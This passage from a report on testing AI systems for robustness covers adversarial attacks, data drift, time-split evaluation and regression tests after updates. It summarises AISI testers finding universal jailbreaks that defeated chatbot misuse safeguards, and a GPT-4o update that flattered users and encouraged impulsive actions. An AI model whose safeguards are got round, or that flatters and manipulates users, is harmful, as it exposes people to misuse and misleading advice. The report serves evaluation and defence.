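where σ² is the ordinary average squared error, c is about 0.8 and ‖θ‖ is the size of the weights. The last two terms are the price of being open to attack, and training can reduce it by making ‖θ‖ smaller. When the attack's limit is a straight-line distance, ‖θ‖ is the straight-line length of the weights. A weight of 1 on one feature has length 1, but two weights of ½ have a length of only about 0.71. The model therefore gains by spreading its weight over more features, including spurious ones, because an opponent then has to spread the attack too.

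If the limit instead applies to each feature separately, an opponent can alter every feature by the full amount, and ‖θ‖ becomes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 in both cases. Spreading the weight then helps only if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale than the useful one. In tests on five benchmarks, 20 adversarially trained image models relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained models did. The effect was stronger for training with the straight-line limit, as the theory would suggest.

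Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared 55 models and found the same conflict. Adversarial training improved resistance to attack but worsened results on most of the datasets that represented natural change. Training first on more data improved those results, consistent with what Taori and colleagues had seen.

The two kinds of robustness do not always conflict. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyses a model with one useful feature and one spurious one. When the spurious feature matched the right answer often but not almost always, adding attacks with a per-feature limit to the training data reduced the model's reliance on it. When the spurious feature matched almost always, adding the attacks still helped if the useful feature was easy to learn.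 The evidence is mathematical, with checks on artificial data, so it shows that the conflict can be avoided but not how often real systems avoid it.

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (2022), models that resisted attacks better in the setting where they were trained also resisted them better in a new one, but they were less accurate there on ordinary inputs. This is compatible with the results above, because a model can remain hard to attack in a new setting while making more mistakes when it is not under attack.

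### How rules and guides draw the line

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) deals with ordinary faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. It applies to "high-risk" systems, whose errors could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. Its first paragraph requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the life cycle. The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it, which would give a hospital a figure to compare with its own later results. The UK White Paper provides no such figure. The article itself sets no number and leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage.

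Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those caused by its interaction with people or other systems. It suggests backup plans and duplicate components. For systems that keep learning after release, it also requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs and distort later results. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The attacks it lists to guard against include adversarial examples and the corruption of training data.

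A slow change in the patient population does not fit easily into either paragraph, because it is not an attack and may not be an error or fault. It fits best under the first paragraph's requirement of consistency, supported by the duty in Article 72 to monitor systems after release. People who game a system are also hard to classify. A patient who exaggerates a symptom to be seen sooner gives the hospital misleading inputs, but "unauthorised third party" seems the wrong description because anyone may use the triage desk.

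The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, made a similar distinction for public bodies four years before the White Paper. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, puts concept drift under "Risks posed to accuracy and reliability" and adversarial attacks under "Risks posed to security and robustness". He uses "concept drift" broadly, to mean any change in the distribution.

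Leslie discusses drift and attacks under separate headings and gives different advice for each. For drift, he tells teams to plan for changes in the data, and in his template for reassessing a live system he asks whether they have retuned and retrained the model to keep up. For attacks, he recommends strengthening the model, including by adversarial training, and adding a way to detect altered inputs while the system runs.

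Leslie's guide and the EU Act make nearly the same distinction but use the word "robustness" for opposite halves of it. Article 15 of the Act puts its robustness measures in the paragraph on errors and feedback, and covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity. Leslie's guide includes attacks under robustness, but not drift. A hospital that asked its supplier for "evidence of robustness" could therefore receive a report on either subject, and would do better to name the changes it has in mind.

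### When opponents adapt

Spam filters and fraud detectors face temporal and adversarial change at once. Spammers and fraudsters can see which attempts succeed and copy them, so their deliberate efforts to defeat the model change the data over time. Over a year, these changes can look just like an ordinary shift in a bank's records.

The scores in the blood-test example can illustrate such a change if they instead come from a bank's fraud detector. Honest payments average −2, frauds average +2 and the bank blocks anything above 0, so it misses 2.3% of frauds. The fraudsters then learn to make their payments look more ordinary, which lowers their average to +1, and the bank misses 15.9%. Moving the cut to −0.5 reduces missed frauds to 6.7%, but raises the share of honest payments blocked from 2.3% to 6.7%. The faulty laboratory machine shifted both groups together, so a new cut fully restored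 the test's accuracy. A new cut can't do the same for the bank because the fraudsters have narrowed the gap between the groups, and they can also adapt to the new cut.

Measured resistance to attack can therefore decay even if the model, the data and ε all stay the same. The true adversarial risk cannot rise in that case, because the adversarial formula already assumes the worst allowed change and contains no date. But testers rarely know the true risk. They measure the damage from the attacks they can think of, which shows only that the risk is at least that high. As Liu and colleagues note, new attacks can get past defences that held against existing ones. In *RobustBench*, a standard test of adversarial robustness, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore invited outsiders to add attacks adapted to each defence.

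Opponents may also gain tools or knowledge that let them make larger changes, which means a larger ε. A developer could include this in the temporal definition by using εₜ for the largest change opponents can make in month t and requiring the adversarial risk to stay within τ every month. The hard part is estimating εₜ for future months.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), published in December 2025, compares how long AISI's testers needed to defeat the safeguards against misuse in two leading chatbots released six months apart. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a system to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse. For biological misuse, finding one took an expert 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

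This trend in how developers build safeguards is encouraging, but the comparison is between two different systems and doesn't show whether either system's safeguards weakened after release. To measure that, AISI would have to attack the same version again a year later. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour attack required the testers to invent a new one. If someone published the new attack and the developer did not fix the weakness, a later attack might take only minutes.

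The improvement was also uneven. AISI defeated every system it tested, and basic, widely available attacks worked on some recent ones. Progress was slower outside biological misuse and for open-weight systems, whose developers publish the model for anyone to run. A developer can repair a system on its own computers when a new attack appears, but it cannot recall copies that other people already hold, so any decay in those copies' safeguards is permanent.

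AISI also found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Differences in ability accounted for about 10% of the differences in resistance, and the effort developers put into defences seemed to matter far more. Moving to a more capable model will therefore not necessarily make a hospital's or bank's system harder to attack.

A later test shows how hard it is to keep such results up to date. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed. It also can't be used to extend the biological trend, because the test concerned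 cyber misuse.

### Whether the distinction collapses

Such cases suggest that the distinction depends only on which changes someone lists. An attack replaces the usual inputs with others, so it is a distribution shift. Taori and colleagues class adversarial examples as synthetic distribution shifts, and Moayeri and colleagues also call them a distribution shift. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) goes further and models an opponent who can shift the whole test distribution. If a system faces opponents, the hospital or bank can include their possible actions in the class C, and adversarial robustness becomes one part of temporal robustness.

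An engineer can also merge the two problems by treating changes in the world as if an opponent had chosen them, and training a model to do well on the worst distribution within some distance of today's. Researchers call this distributionally robust optimisation. It doesn't assume that anyone intends harm, and the engineer of a system such as a spam filter doesn't have to decide which changes are deliberate.

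The argument is correct as a point about definitions, because the working definition of temporal robustness places no limit on what causes the changes in C. But this does not mean that one test is enough for both temporal and adversarial robustness.

Random sampling can estimate an average well but is likely to miss a rare disaster. In the example with 100 features, a tester could repeatedly move every feature by 0.2 in a random direction and keep getting an error of about 2.5%. The chance that one random try pushes all 100 features the harmful way for a given patient is about 1 in 10³⁰. An opponent who knows how the model works can find that combination immediately, so the tester has to search for it too. If the tester finds nothing, the search may have been too poor to find a harmful combination that exists.

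A search for the worst case doesn't show how a model will perform in a normal month. The hospital needs to know how many urgent patients its model will miss next winter, and to estimate that it needs recent cases with known correct answers. If it planned only for the worst distribution it could imagine, it might reject a model that would have served its patients well.

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, reach a practical version of the same conclusion in a study of a driverless regional train. They consider it generally impractical to measure an AI system's overall robustness, so they recommend that engineers break the concern down into specific conditions, such as fog or heavy rain for the train, and give each a requirement that the system clearly meets or fails. They treat data drift as a separate concern that arises after release.

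A developer might first test a spam filter by training it on messages up to a certain date and scoring it on later ones, as researchers do for malware detectors with a method called TESSERACT. The later messages contain real changes that spammers made, so the test captures some of their adaptation. But those spammers were trying to get past the filters in use at the time, not the new one. To show how the new filter might perform once spammers try to evade it, testers have to attack it directly.

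## Testing a model on data from after its training

A time-split test trains a model on data up to a certain date and scores it on data from after that date. A hospital with triage records from 2019 to 2024 could train a model on records through 2022, then count how many urgent patients it would have missed in 2023 and 2024. The hospital doesn't have to wait two years for the answer because it already has the later records. The model's training data includes nothing from after the split, just as it would have if the hospital had started using the model at the beginning of 2023.

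### Why a random split hides decline

Developers more often shuffle all their records, train on perhaps 80% of them and test on the rest. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training cases, but both parts contain records from every year. Suppose the new infection from the earlier example arrived in 2024. After a random split, most of the 2024 cases are in the training data, so the model has already learned about the infection when it is tested. A model trained in 2022 and used in 2024 would not have learned about it.

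Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the difference for software that detects malicious Android apps. They collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and ran two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) with recall R (the share of malware caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

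The malware detector DREBIN scored 0.91 under ten-fold cross-validation, which repeats a random split until every app has served as a test case. It scored 0.58 when the researchers trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. Another detector, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Malware comes in families of close variants, and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training data, whereas in real use new families keep appearing. Some of the drop may be due to less training data, because the time-split detectors learned from one year of apps and the others from most of three years.

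Information about dates can also leak less obviously, when the malicious training apps come from a different period than the harmless ones. In a test with such data, DREBIN scored 0.77 and MaMaDroid 0.65, well above their realistic scores. A detector can do well here by learning to tell old apps from new ones, for example by whether they use a recently added Android function.

A correct time split can still hide decline if the test set has the wrong mix of cases. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 with cross-validation and 0.96 with the time split. The 0.96 is little evidence of robustness, because a detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on the same test. Nine in ten of its alarms would be right, and it would catch all the malware. Pendlebury and colleagues gathered estimates that put the real share of malware among Android apps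 between 6% and about 19%.

The researchers propose comparing detectors by AUT, or "area under time", which condenses a detector's scores over the test period into one number. This number is useful for ranking, but a hospital with a monthly limit would also need the monthly scores.

### Wild-Time and the first broad comparison

Results like these came one field at a time until *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) combined five collections of dated records into a common benchmark with six tasks. The table gives the scores of ordinarily trained models, first on held-out cases from the training period and then on later ones. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for hospital deaths, which are scored by AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

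| Task | Years covered | Training period | Later periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex of a pupil from a school portrait | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use from a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news story from its headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
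| Field of a research paper from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

These scores come from the fixed evaluation, which uses one split date per task and reports both the average score over later periods and the score in the worst one. The gap can be large. On the portraits, the models averaged 79.5% over the later years but 63.1% in the worst one. The streaming evaluation moves the split date forward step by step, updates the model each time and tests it on the next few periods. This is closer to how a company that regularly updates its models would work. Both evaluations led to much the same conclusions.

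The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in its table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting scores. Even that is probably larger than a typical model would show, because Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets with a substantial drop and left out a rainfall dataset that showed no clear decline. For each dataset they accepted, they then tried a range of split dates and kept the one with the largest drop. This is a reasonable way to build a hard test for comparing methods, but the results don't measure how much the average deployed model declines.

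Wild-Time compares ordinary training with 12 alternatives. Some search for patterns that hold in every period, while others update the model one period at a time and try to preserve what it learned before. None was consistently better than ordinary training. One updating method, elastic weight consolidation, raised the score for predicting hospital readmissions from 61.3% to 66.4% and for classifying research papers from 45.9% to 50.4%. But it lowered the score for classifying land use from 54.1% to 44.0% and for predicting hospital deaths from 72.9% to 62.1%.

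A method called CORAL-T had the best average score for predicting hospital deaths, 78.0%, five points above ordinary training. But its score in its worst period was slightly lower than that of ordinary training (64.8% against 65.8%), so it would not have helped a hospital that needs scores to stay above a minimum in every period. The five-point gain could also be chance, because the average for ordinary training had a standard deviation of about nine points across three runs.

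The models in *Wild-Time* were small, and its scores are now mainly of historical interest. Two 2026 studies reuse some of its data to examine how much of a drop in performance comes from the model being out of date, and which kinds of model have the largest drops.

### Harder data or an outdated model

Suppose a model trained on records up to 2022 scores 90% on held-out 2022 records and 80% on 2024 records. A second model, trained on records up to 2024, scores 84% on held-out 2024 records. Six points of the first model's ten-point drop reflect harder data, because even the up-to-date model scores six points below 90%, and the other four reflect the first model being out of date.

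The calculation assumes that the two training sets have similar numbers of records and equally reliable labels. If the second model had trained on twice as many records, part of its 84% might be due to the extra records, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that part to the first model's age. The split also depends on the training method. A model trained with a better method might have scored 88% on the 2024 records, and then fewer of the lost points would be attributed to harder data.

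Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, build three metrics on this comparison. Let A(t, τ) be the accuracy on period τ of a model trained on period t (here τ is a date, not the risk limit). Their basic quantity is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

capped at 1. In the example it is 80/84, or about 0.95, so the old model keeps 95% of the accuracy that an up-to-date one would have.

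The Temporal Adaptation Score applies the same idea to several later periods. It divides the old model's average accuracy on those periods by the average accuracy of models trained on each of them. In the portrait data, one model trained around 1970 scored about 99% on its own period and 77% on later ones, and its adaptation score was about 90%. The models trained on the later periods must therefore have averaged roughly 86%. Of the 22 points the old model lost, about 13 came from the later portraits being harder and about 9 from the model being outdated.

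The Stability Horizon is meant to measure how long a model stays good enough. It is the largest number of periods h for which g(t, t + h) is at least a chosen threshold, δ. On the satellite images, a model using a method called MoCo started with 32.8% accuracy and had a horizon of 2.9 years, while one using synaptic intelligence started at 30.8% and had a horizon of 4.8 years. Those figures use δ = 0.6, so a model could lose 40% of the attainable accuracy and still count as stable. The formula also uses the last period that meets the threshold, even if the model fell below it earlier. A model that failed in its second year and recovered in its fifth would have a horizon of at least five years. A hospital should instead stop counting at the first failure, because the later recovery would not help patients seen in the second year.

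The third metric, the Drift Horizon, adds up how far accuracy has moved from its starting level and reports when the total becomes too large:

S(h) = max(0, S(h − 1) + |A(t, t + h) − A(t, t)| − ε)

Here S(0) is 0, ε is a small allowance for random variation, and the horizon is the first h at which S exceeds a limit. This metric uses raw accuracy, so unlike g it does not separate harder data from an outdated model, and it also counts improvement as drift. Iovine and colleagues found values of about six years for most methods and suggest that the methods share a limit on adaptation. Their detailed results for one method support a simpler explanation, that the values are similar because the data covered only six years. Eight of that method's ten models never crossed the limit in that time, and the researchers recorded each as 7.

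Yao and colleagues had run a related check, training new models on data from all periods and testing them on the later ones. For hospital deaths, these models scored 91.0%, matching the original score within the training period, so the whole 18-point drop seems to come from outdated models. For hospital returns, the new models scored 57.2%, below the 61.3% of the old ones, so adding later records did not help. This result contradicts the paper's conclusion that the check proves harder data does not explain the drop on any task. The new models' scores would also be too high if their training data overlapped with the test cases, which the description doesn't rule out.

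The two hospital tasks use records from the same hospital and years, but retraining appears to help with only one of them. Both scores measure accuracy rather than safety.

### Which kinds of model lose most

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compares model designs on three tasks: sorting school portraits by sex (1905 to 2013), predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews (2014 to 2023) and assigning research papers to subjects (2000 to 2025). It arranges the results in drift matrices, in which each row is a model trained on all data up to a certain date and each column is a test period. The three scores in the worked example are three cells of such a matrix. A model's decay is its average score on the period it was trained up to, minus its average score on later periods.

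For the portraits, the designs ranged from plain networks, which treat an image as an unordered list of pixels, to convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns anywhere in it. Holzinger and Colletti also tested frozen encoders, which are large models that others had already trained on different images. They added only a small final layer to these models.

The convolutional networks were the most accurate within the training period, at up to about 93%, but the medium and large ones lost nearly 14 points on later years. The smallest plain network started at 69% and lost only 7 points. The frozen encoders lost between 8 and 10. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that raise accuracy within the training period are the least robust over time. As evidence, they map which pixels most influence each network. When they extended the training data from 1950 to 1970, the most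 influential pixels for the convolutional network narrowed to two spots at the eyes, while those for a plain network stayed spread over the whole frame. Such a precise cue may work well for one generation's portraits and stop working as hairstyles, clothing and photography change.

That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it by altering the features. Size may also matter, since the smallest convolutional network lost less than the larger ones. A weak model's score also has less room to fall before it reaches chance. Guessing scores about 50% on this task, so the smallest plain network started 19 points above chance and lost 37% of that margin. The large convolutional network started about 43 points above chance and lost 32% of its margin.

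The networks that decayed most were still the best on later portraits. The large convolutional network averaged 79% on future years, while the smallest plain network averaged 62%. A hospital that chose its triage model for low decay could therefore choose one that performs poorly from the start and stays that way.

Amazon reviews showed a similar pattern. Networks that read a review word by word fitted the training period closely, but their error grew the most afterward. A simpler network that ignores word order was steadier but, on average, still less accurate on later reviews. However, when Holzinger and Colletti took models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014 and tested them on the following years, the simpler networks had the lower error. A model that will go many years without an update may therefore need a different design from one updated every year.

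The pattern did not appear for research papers. All the designs trained on that task started with nearly the same score and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points. One frozen encoder, DeBERTa-v3, decayed the least of any model on Amazon reviews. On papers it lost 6.5 points, more than all but one of the other models, so its stability evidently depends on the task.

### How models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied how models decline with age, meaning the time since their last training. They used 32 datasets: patient delays at 4 clinics, flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 shares, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They tried four common types of model on each dataset, from linear regression to a neural network, making 128 combinations. They simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training a model on one year of data before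 a random date and testing it on data from days, months or years later. They measured decline by dividing the later error by the error at training time.

Vela and colleagues report that quality declined in 91% of the combinations, or about 116 of them, but they don't state how much worse a combination had to get before it counted. Their only cutoff, a doubling of the error, applies to a separate calculation on two sample datasets. If any lasting rise in error was enough, the 91% may include many models that a user would have happily kept. The figure therefore doesn't show that 91% of AI models fail, though people often quote it that way.

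How serious a doubled error is depends on how accurate the model was at the start. The models initially explained between 70% and 90% of the variation in what they predicted. If that variation stays the same, doubling the error lowers the best model from 90% to 80% and the weakest from 70% to 40%. The ratio also doesn't separate the two causes from the worked example, because there was no freshly trained model to show whether the later data had become harder to predict.

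Some models got worse slowly, and others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On the weather data, a neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear model's error barely changed. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the errors varied more, so individual predictions became less dependable. Some errors rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, even for flight and patient delays, where the raw data had no visible seasonal pattern.

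Vela and colleagues argue that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which changes in the data can trigger but not fully explain. This is hard to accept as stated, because the average error of a fixed model depends only on the model and the distribution of cases. If neither changes, the average error can't change. The researchers screened their datasets for abrupt changes in the quantity they were predicting, but subtler changes could have gone undetected. Their comparisons do support the weaker claim that the amount of visible change in the data is a poor predictor of how much a given model's performance will decline.

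### Time splits for language models

A language model learns from a large share of the public web, so a time-split test needs a very large number of dated web pages. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) used 114 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the first release, then updated them with each later one. They tested the resulting models on pages from every period and on dated material from Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites and the manuals of two programming libraries.

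Li and colleagues took care to keep later data from influencing training on earlier data. They did not use an earlier project's filter for selecting good pages, because it had been trained on pages from all years and might have favoured pages in the 2013 data that resembled later ones. They also chose their training settings using only the first ten periods.

The main measure was how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Models that learned only from each new release got worse at predicting older pages. Mixing old pages into each update, a technique called replay, largely prevented this. When old pages made up half of each update and the learning rate gradually shrank, a continually updated model nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, and it used 2.6 times less computation.

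Too much replay caused the opposite problem. If every past release gets an equal share, only 1% of the training text is new by the hundredth update. The best amount of replay varied by subject. Replay helped with mathematics and the NumPy library, where old pages remain useful, but hurt with PyTorch, a library that changes quickly, and with the programming site Stack Overflow. An update that improves a model's average performance can therefore make it worse on a subject that some users depend on.

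These tests do not measure safety. Li and colleagues tested models that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A chatbot might predict new text well but give worse medical advice than before, or get worse at predicting new text but still refuse the same requests.

Li and colleagues knew what data their models had been trained on and when, but outsiders who test a commercial model usually don't. The developer may publish a training cut-off, but a single date can't describe data from many sources. Web pages about an event keep appearing for years, so the training data may contain little about the months just before the cut-off. The developer may also have added newer material in a later stage of training, and a chatbot that can search the web can find information from after its cut-off. If a model correctly answers questions about a month after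 its stated cut-off, it may have generalised well from older data, or it may have been trained on data from that month.

Leaked test questions can make a model appear to get worse over time when it hasn't. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a certain kind of question without having seen them before, but a fifth of the older questions were in its training data with their answers, and it gets all of those right. It then scores 76% on the old questions and 70% on newly written ones, although its ability is the same on both sets. If the new questions had leaked as well, the leak could hide a real decline. Testers can reduce the problem by writing questions after the model's release and keeping them private, but they then have to show that the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

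### What retraining recovers

In the worked example, retraining would recover four of the ten lost points. Recovering the other six would require a better method or more informative readings, such as an additional blood test. The hospital should therefore separate the two causes before paying for a new model. In *Wild-Time*, the check with later data suggests that retraining could have recovered nearly all of the drop in performance at predicting hospital deaths, but none of the drop at predicting hospital returns.

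*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the malware study, found that detectors may not perform consistently over time even with repeated retraining.

Testing a model on recent data is hard partly because correct answers arrive late. Pendlebury and colleagues labelled an app as malware if at least four antivirus programs flagged it. They ended their data in 2016 partly because these verdicts take about a year to settle. Anyone retraining a detector today would have to either trust verdicts that may still change or leave out the past year's malware, which the detector most needs to learn about. The delay is shorter for a triage model, but the hospital still may not know for days or weeks whether a patient it sent home was seriously ill.

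Choosing how far back the training data should go is also difficult. Vela and colleagues trained the same type of neural network on three months of weather data and on a full year. The three-month version had a stronger yearly cycle of errors, with higher peaks, because its training data didn't cover the other seasons. But ten years of data would contain more outdated cases. Vela and colleagues also note that people in healthcare and other high-risk fields have preferred to avoid automatic retraining. A retrained model may fail on patients the old one handled correctly.

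### If the future does not resemble the past

A time-split test measures how a model would have coped with changes that have already happened. The main objection is that the next change may be different in kind. If a triage model's performance held up through 2023 and 2024, that doesn't show how it would handle a new infection in 2027. This objection applies especially to the studies in this section because several of them are weighted towards gradual change. Yao and colleagues left out a drug-discovery dataset because its shift was sudden, and Vela and colleagues chose data without abrupt changes. The hospital records in *Wild-Time* end in 2019, just before the pandemic.

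Testing with several split dates shows how much the result depends on the date. In *Drift Happens*, convolutional networks trained on portraits up to 1944 lost nearly 17 points on later years, while those trained up to 1978 did 5 points better on later portraits than on those of 1978 itself. A tester who tried only one of those dates would have drawn a confident but misleading conclusion about the design, without knowing that the result can vary by more than 20 points depending on the split date.

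Testing on a few more dates adds little certainty. Suppose a hospital tests its model on five past years and it stays within the limit in all of them. Even if the years were independent and equally likely to produce a failure, the yearly chance of failure could still be as high as 45%, since at that rate one model in twenty would pass all five years by luck. To rule out a yearly chance above 5% by the same standard, the hospital would need 59 years without a failure.

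Stress scenarios can cover changes that the records don't contain. If the hospital expects new care homes nearby, it can give the older patients in its test data more weight and recalculate the miss rate. To prepare for losing a blood test, it can delete those results from the test data and run the model again. Doctors would have to write realistic cases of a new infection by hand, because no old record contains the right answer for it. Such scenarios show what would happen if a change occurred, but not how likely the change is, and they cover only changes that somebody thought of.

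The hospital can also limit its claim to a stated period. *TESSERACT* lets testers score a detector over a chosen period, such as the next three months. If a triage model stayed within its limit for 12 months after every past split date but sometimes failed by month 18, the hospital has some support for a 12-month claim but none for a two-year claim. The neural network that predicted Basel's weather well for a year before failing would have passed any six-month test.

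A shorter horizon works well against gradual drift because it leaves less time for conditions to change. It works much less well against sudden change, because a new infection can arrive in the first month, and the hospital would then have to detect the failure from its live results.

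## Testing a system when it is updated

A time-split test changes the data while keeping the model fixed, but an update changes the model itself. A nurse can enter the same age, pulse and complaint on Monday and Tuesday and get two different scores because the supplier changed the system overnight. To find what an update has made worse, testers run the same cases through the old and new versions and compare the answers, which is called a regression test.

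### What can change behind one name

Suppose the hospital also uses a large language model chatbot to summarise patients' notes for the triage nurse. Several parts of the chatbot can change while the notes stay the same.

| Part | Example of a change | Does a fixed model version hold it constant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights (the model's adjustable values) | The developer trains a new model | Yes |
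| Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) | The supplier trains the model on doctors' letters | Yes, if each fine-tuned model gets its own version number |
| System prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's text) | A new line asks for shorter summaries | Only if the hospital controls the prompt |
| Tools | The drug database changes its search function | No |
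| Safety filters | A separate program starts blocking some answers | Often not |
| Serving software | Requests go to different computers | No |

Any of these parts can change while the product's name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, all under the same name. A hospital that tested "GPT-4o" in one month could not assume its result still applied six months later. Its test record should list every part in the table, along with the date.

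### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. They gave both versions of each model the same prompts on eight tasks, with a setting that reduced randomness. The table shows some of the results, in per cent.

| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
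| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers correctly identified as prime or not | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Code that ran as delivered and passed its tests | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| The same code after removing non-code text | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| The same questions with a known jailbreak | 78 | 31 | 100 | 96 |

The prime-number test, whose result became famous, used 500 primes and 500 other numbers, with prompts to reason step by step. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version answered "not prime" almost every time, so it was right about half the time.

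The two rows on code show that the result depends heavily on the measure used. The June version of GPT-4 added formatting marks that stopped its code from running. With the marks removed, it solved nine more problems than the March version, though the test had only 50 problems. The update was still a serious failure for a program that passed the code directly to another program.

The paper's first version had tested only primes. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton added 500 numbers that were not prime and found that both versions of GPT-4 were guessing rather than doing the arithmetic. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that the paper had no evidence of a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities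 mainly in its initial training, while fine-tuning affects which of them it displays for a given prompt.

The drop from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from the revised paper, whose test includes numbers that are not prime. The two tests' results may differ because they used different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues sampled from all non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those are even, so a model could get many right by checking the last digit.

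The criticism is right about what the evidence shows. The distinction between behaviour and capability also affects the repair, because a new prompt may restore access to a capability the model still has. But patients are affected by what a system does, even if the model could do better with a different prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves noted that a change in behaviour can affect users much as a loss of capability would. The models are long out of date, so the numbers are only of historical interest.

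GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. It must therefore have gone from right to wrong on between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions, with any losses above 4.2% offset by answers that went from wrong to right.

### Faulty updates that passed their tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

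The update had passed OpenAI's tests before release. Its scores on standard test sets looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the positive results. User approval was a poor check because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had also tested the update's changes separately and found each one beneficial, but it later concluded that together they may have caused the problem.

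OpenAI recognised the fault from early usage and user feedback within two days of the full release. It changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would let behavioural problems block a launch even when quantitative results were good.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces three faults to the software and hardware that run its Claude models. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased this share, which peaked at 16% two days later. In late August, a misconfiguration inserted stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers, and a compiler fault sometimes made the system discard the most probable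 next word. The compiler fault had existed for months, but a workaround had hidden it until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The first fault was also too small for an ordinary test to find. If the wrong server spoiled half the answers it handled, a 0.8% routing error would lower accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, or four cases in a test of 1,000. A test that bypasses the live routing system can't detect a routing error at all. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't investigate until late that month because the complaints looked like normal variation and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic fixed the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. The company then developed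 more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces complaints about the assistant's quality to three changes in the product, and says the service that gives other developers direct access to the models was unaffected. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. On 26 March, it released a change with a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Several weeks of testing had found no regression from that line, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

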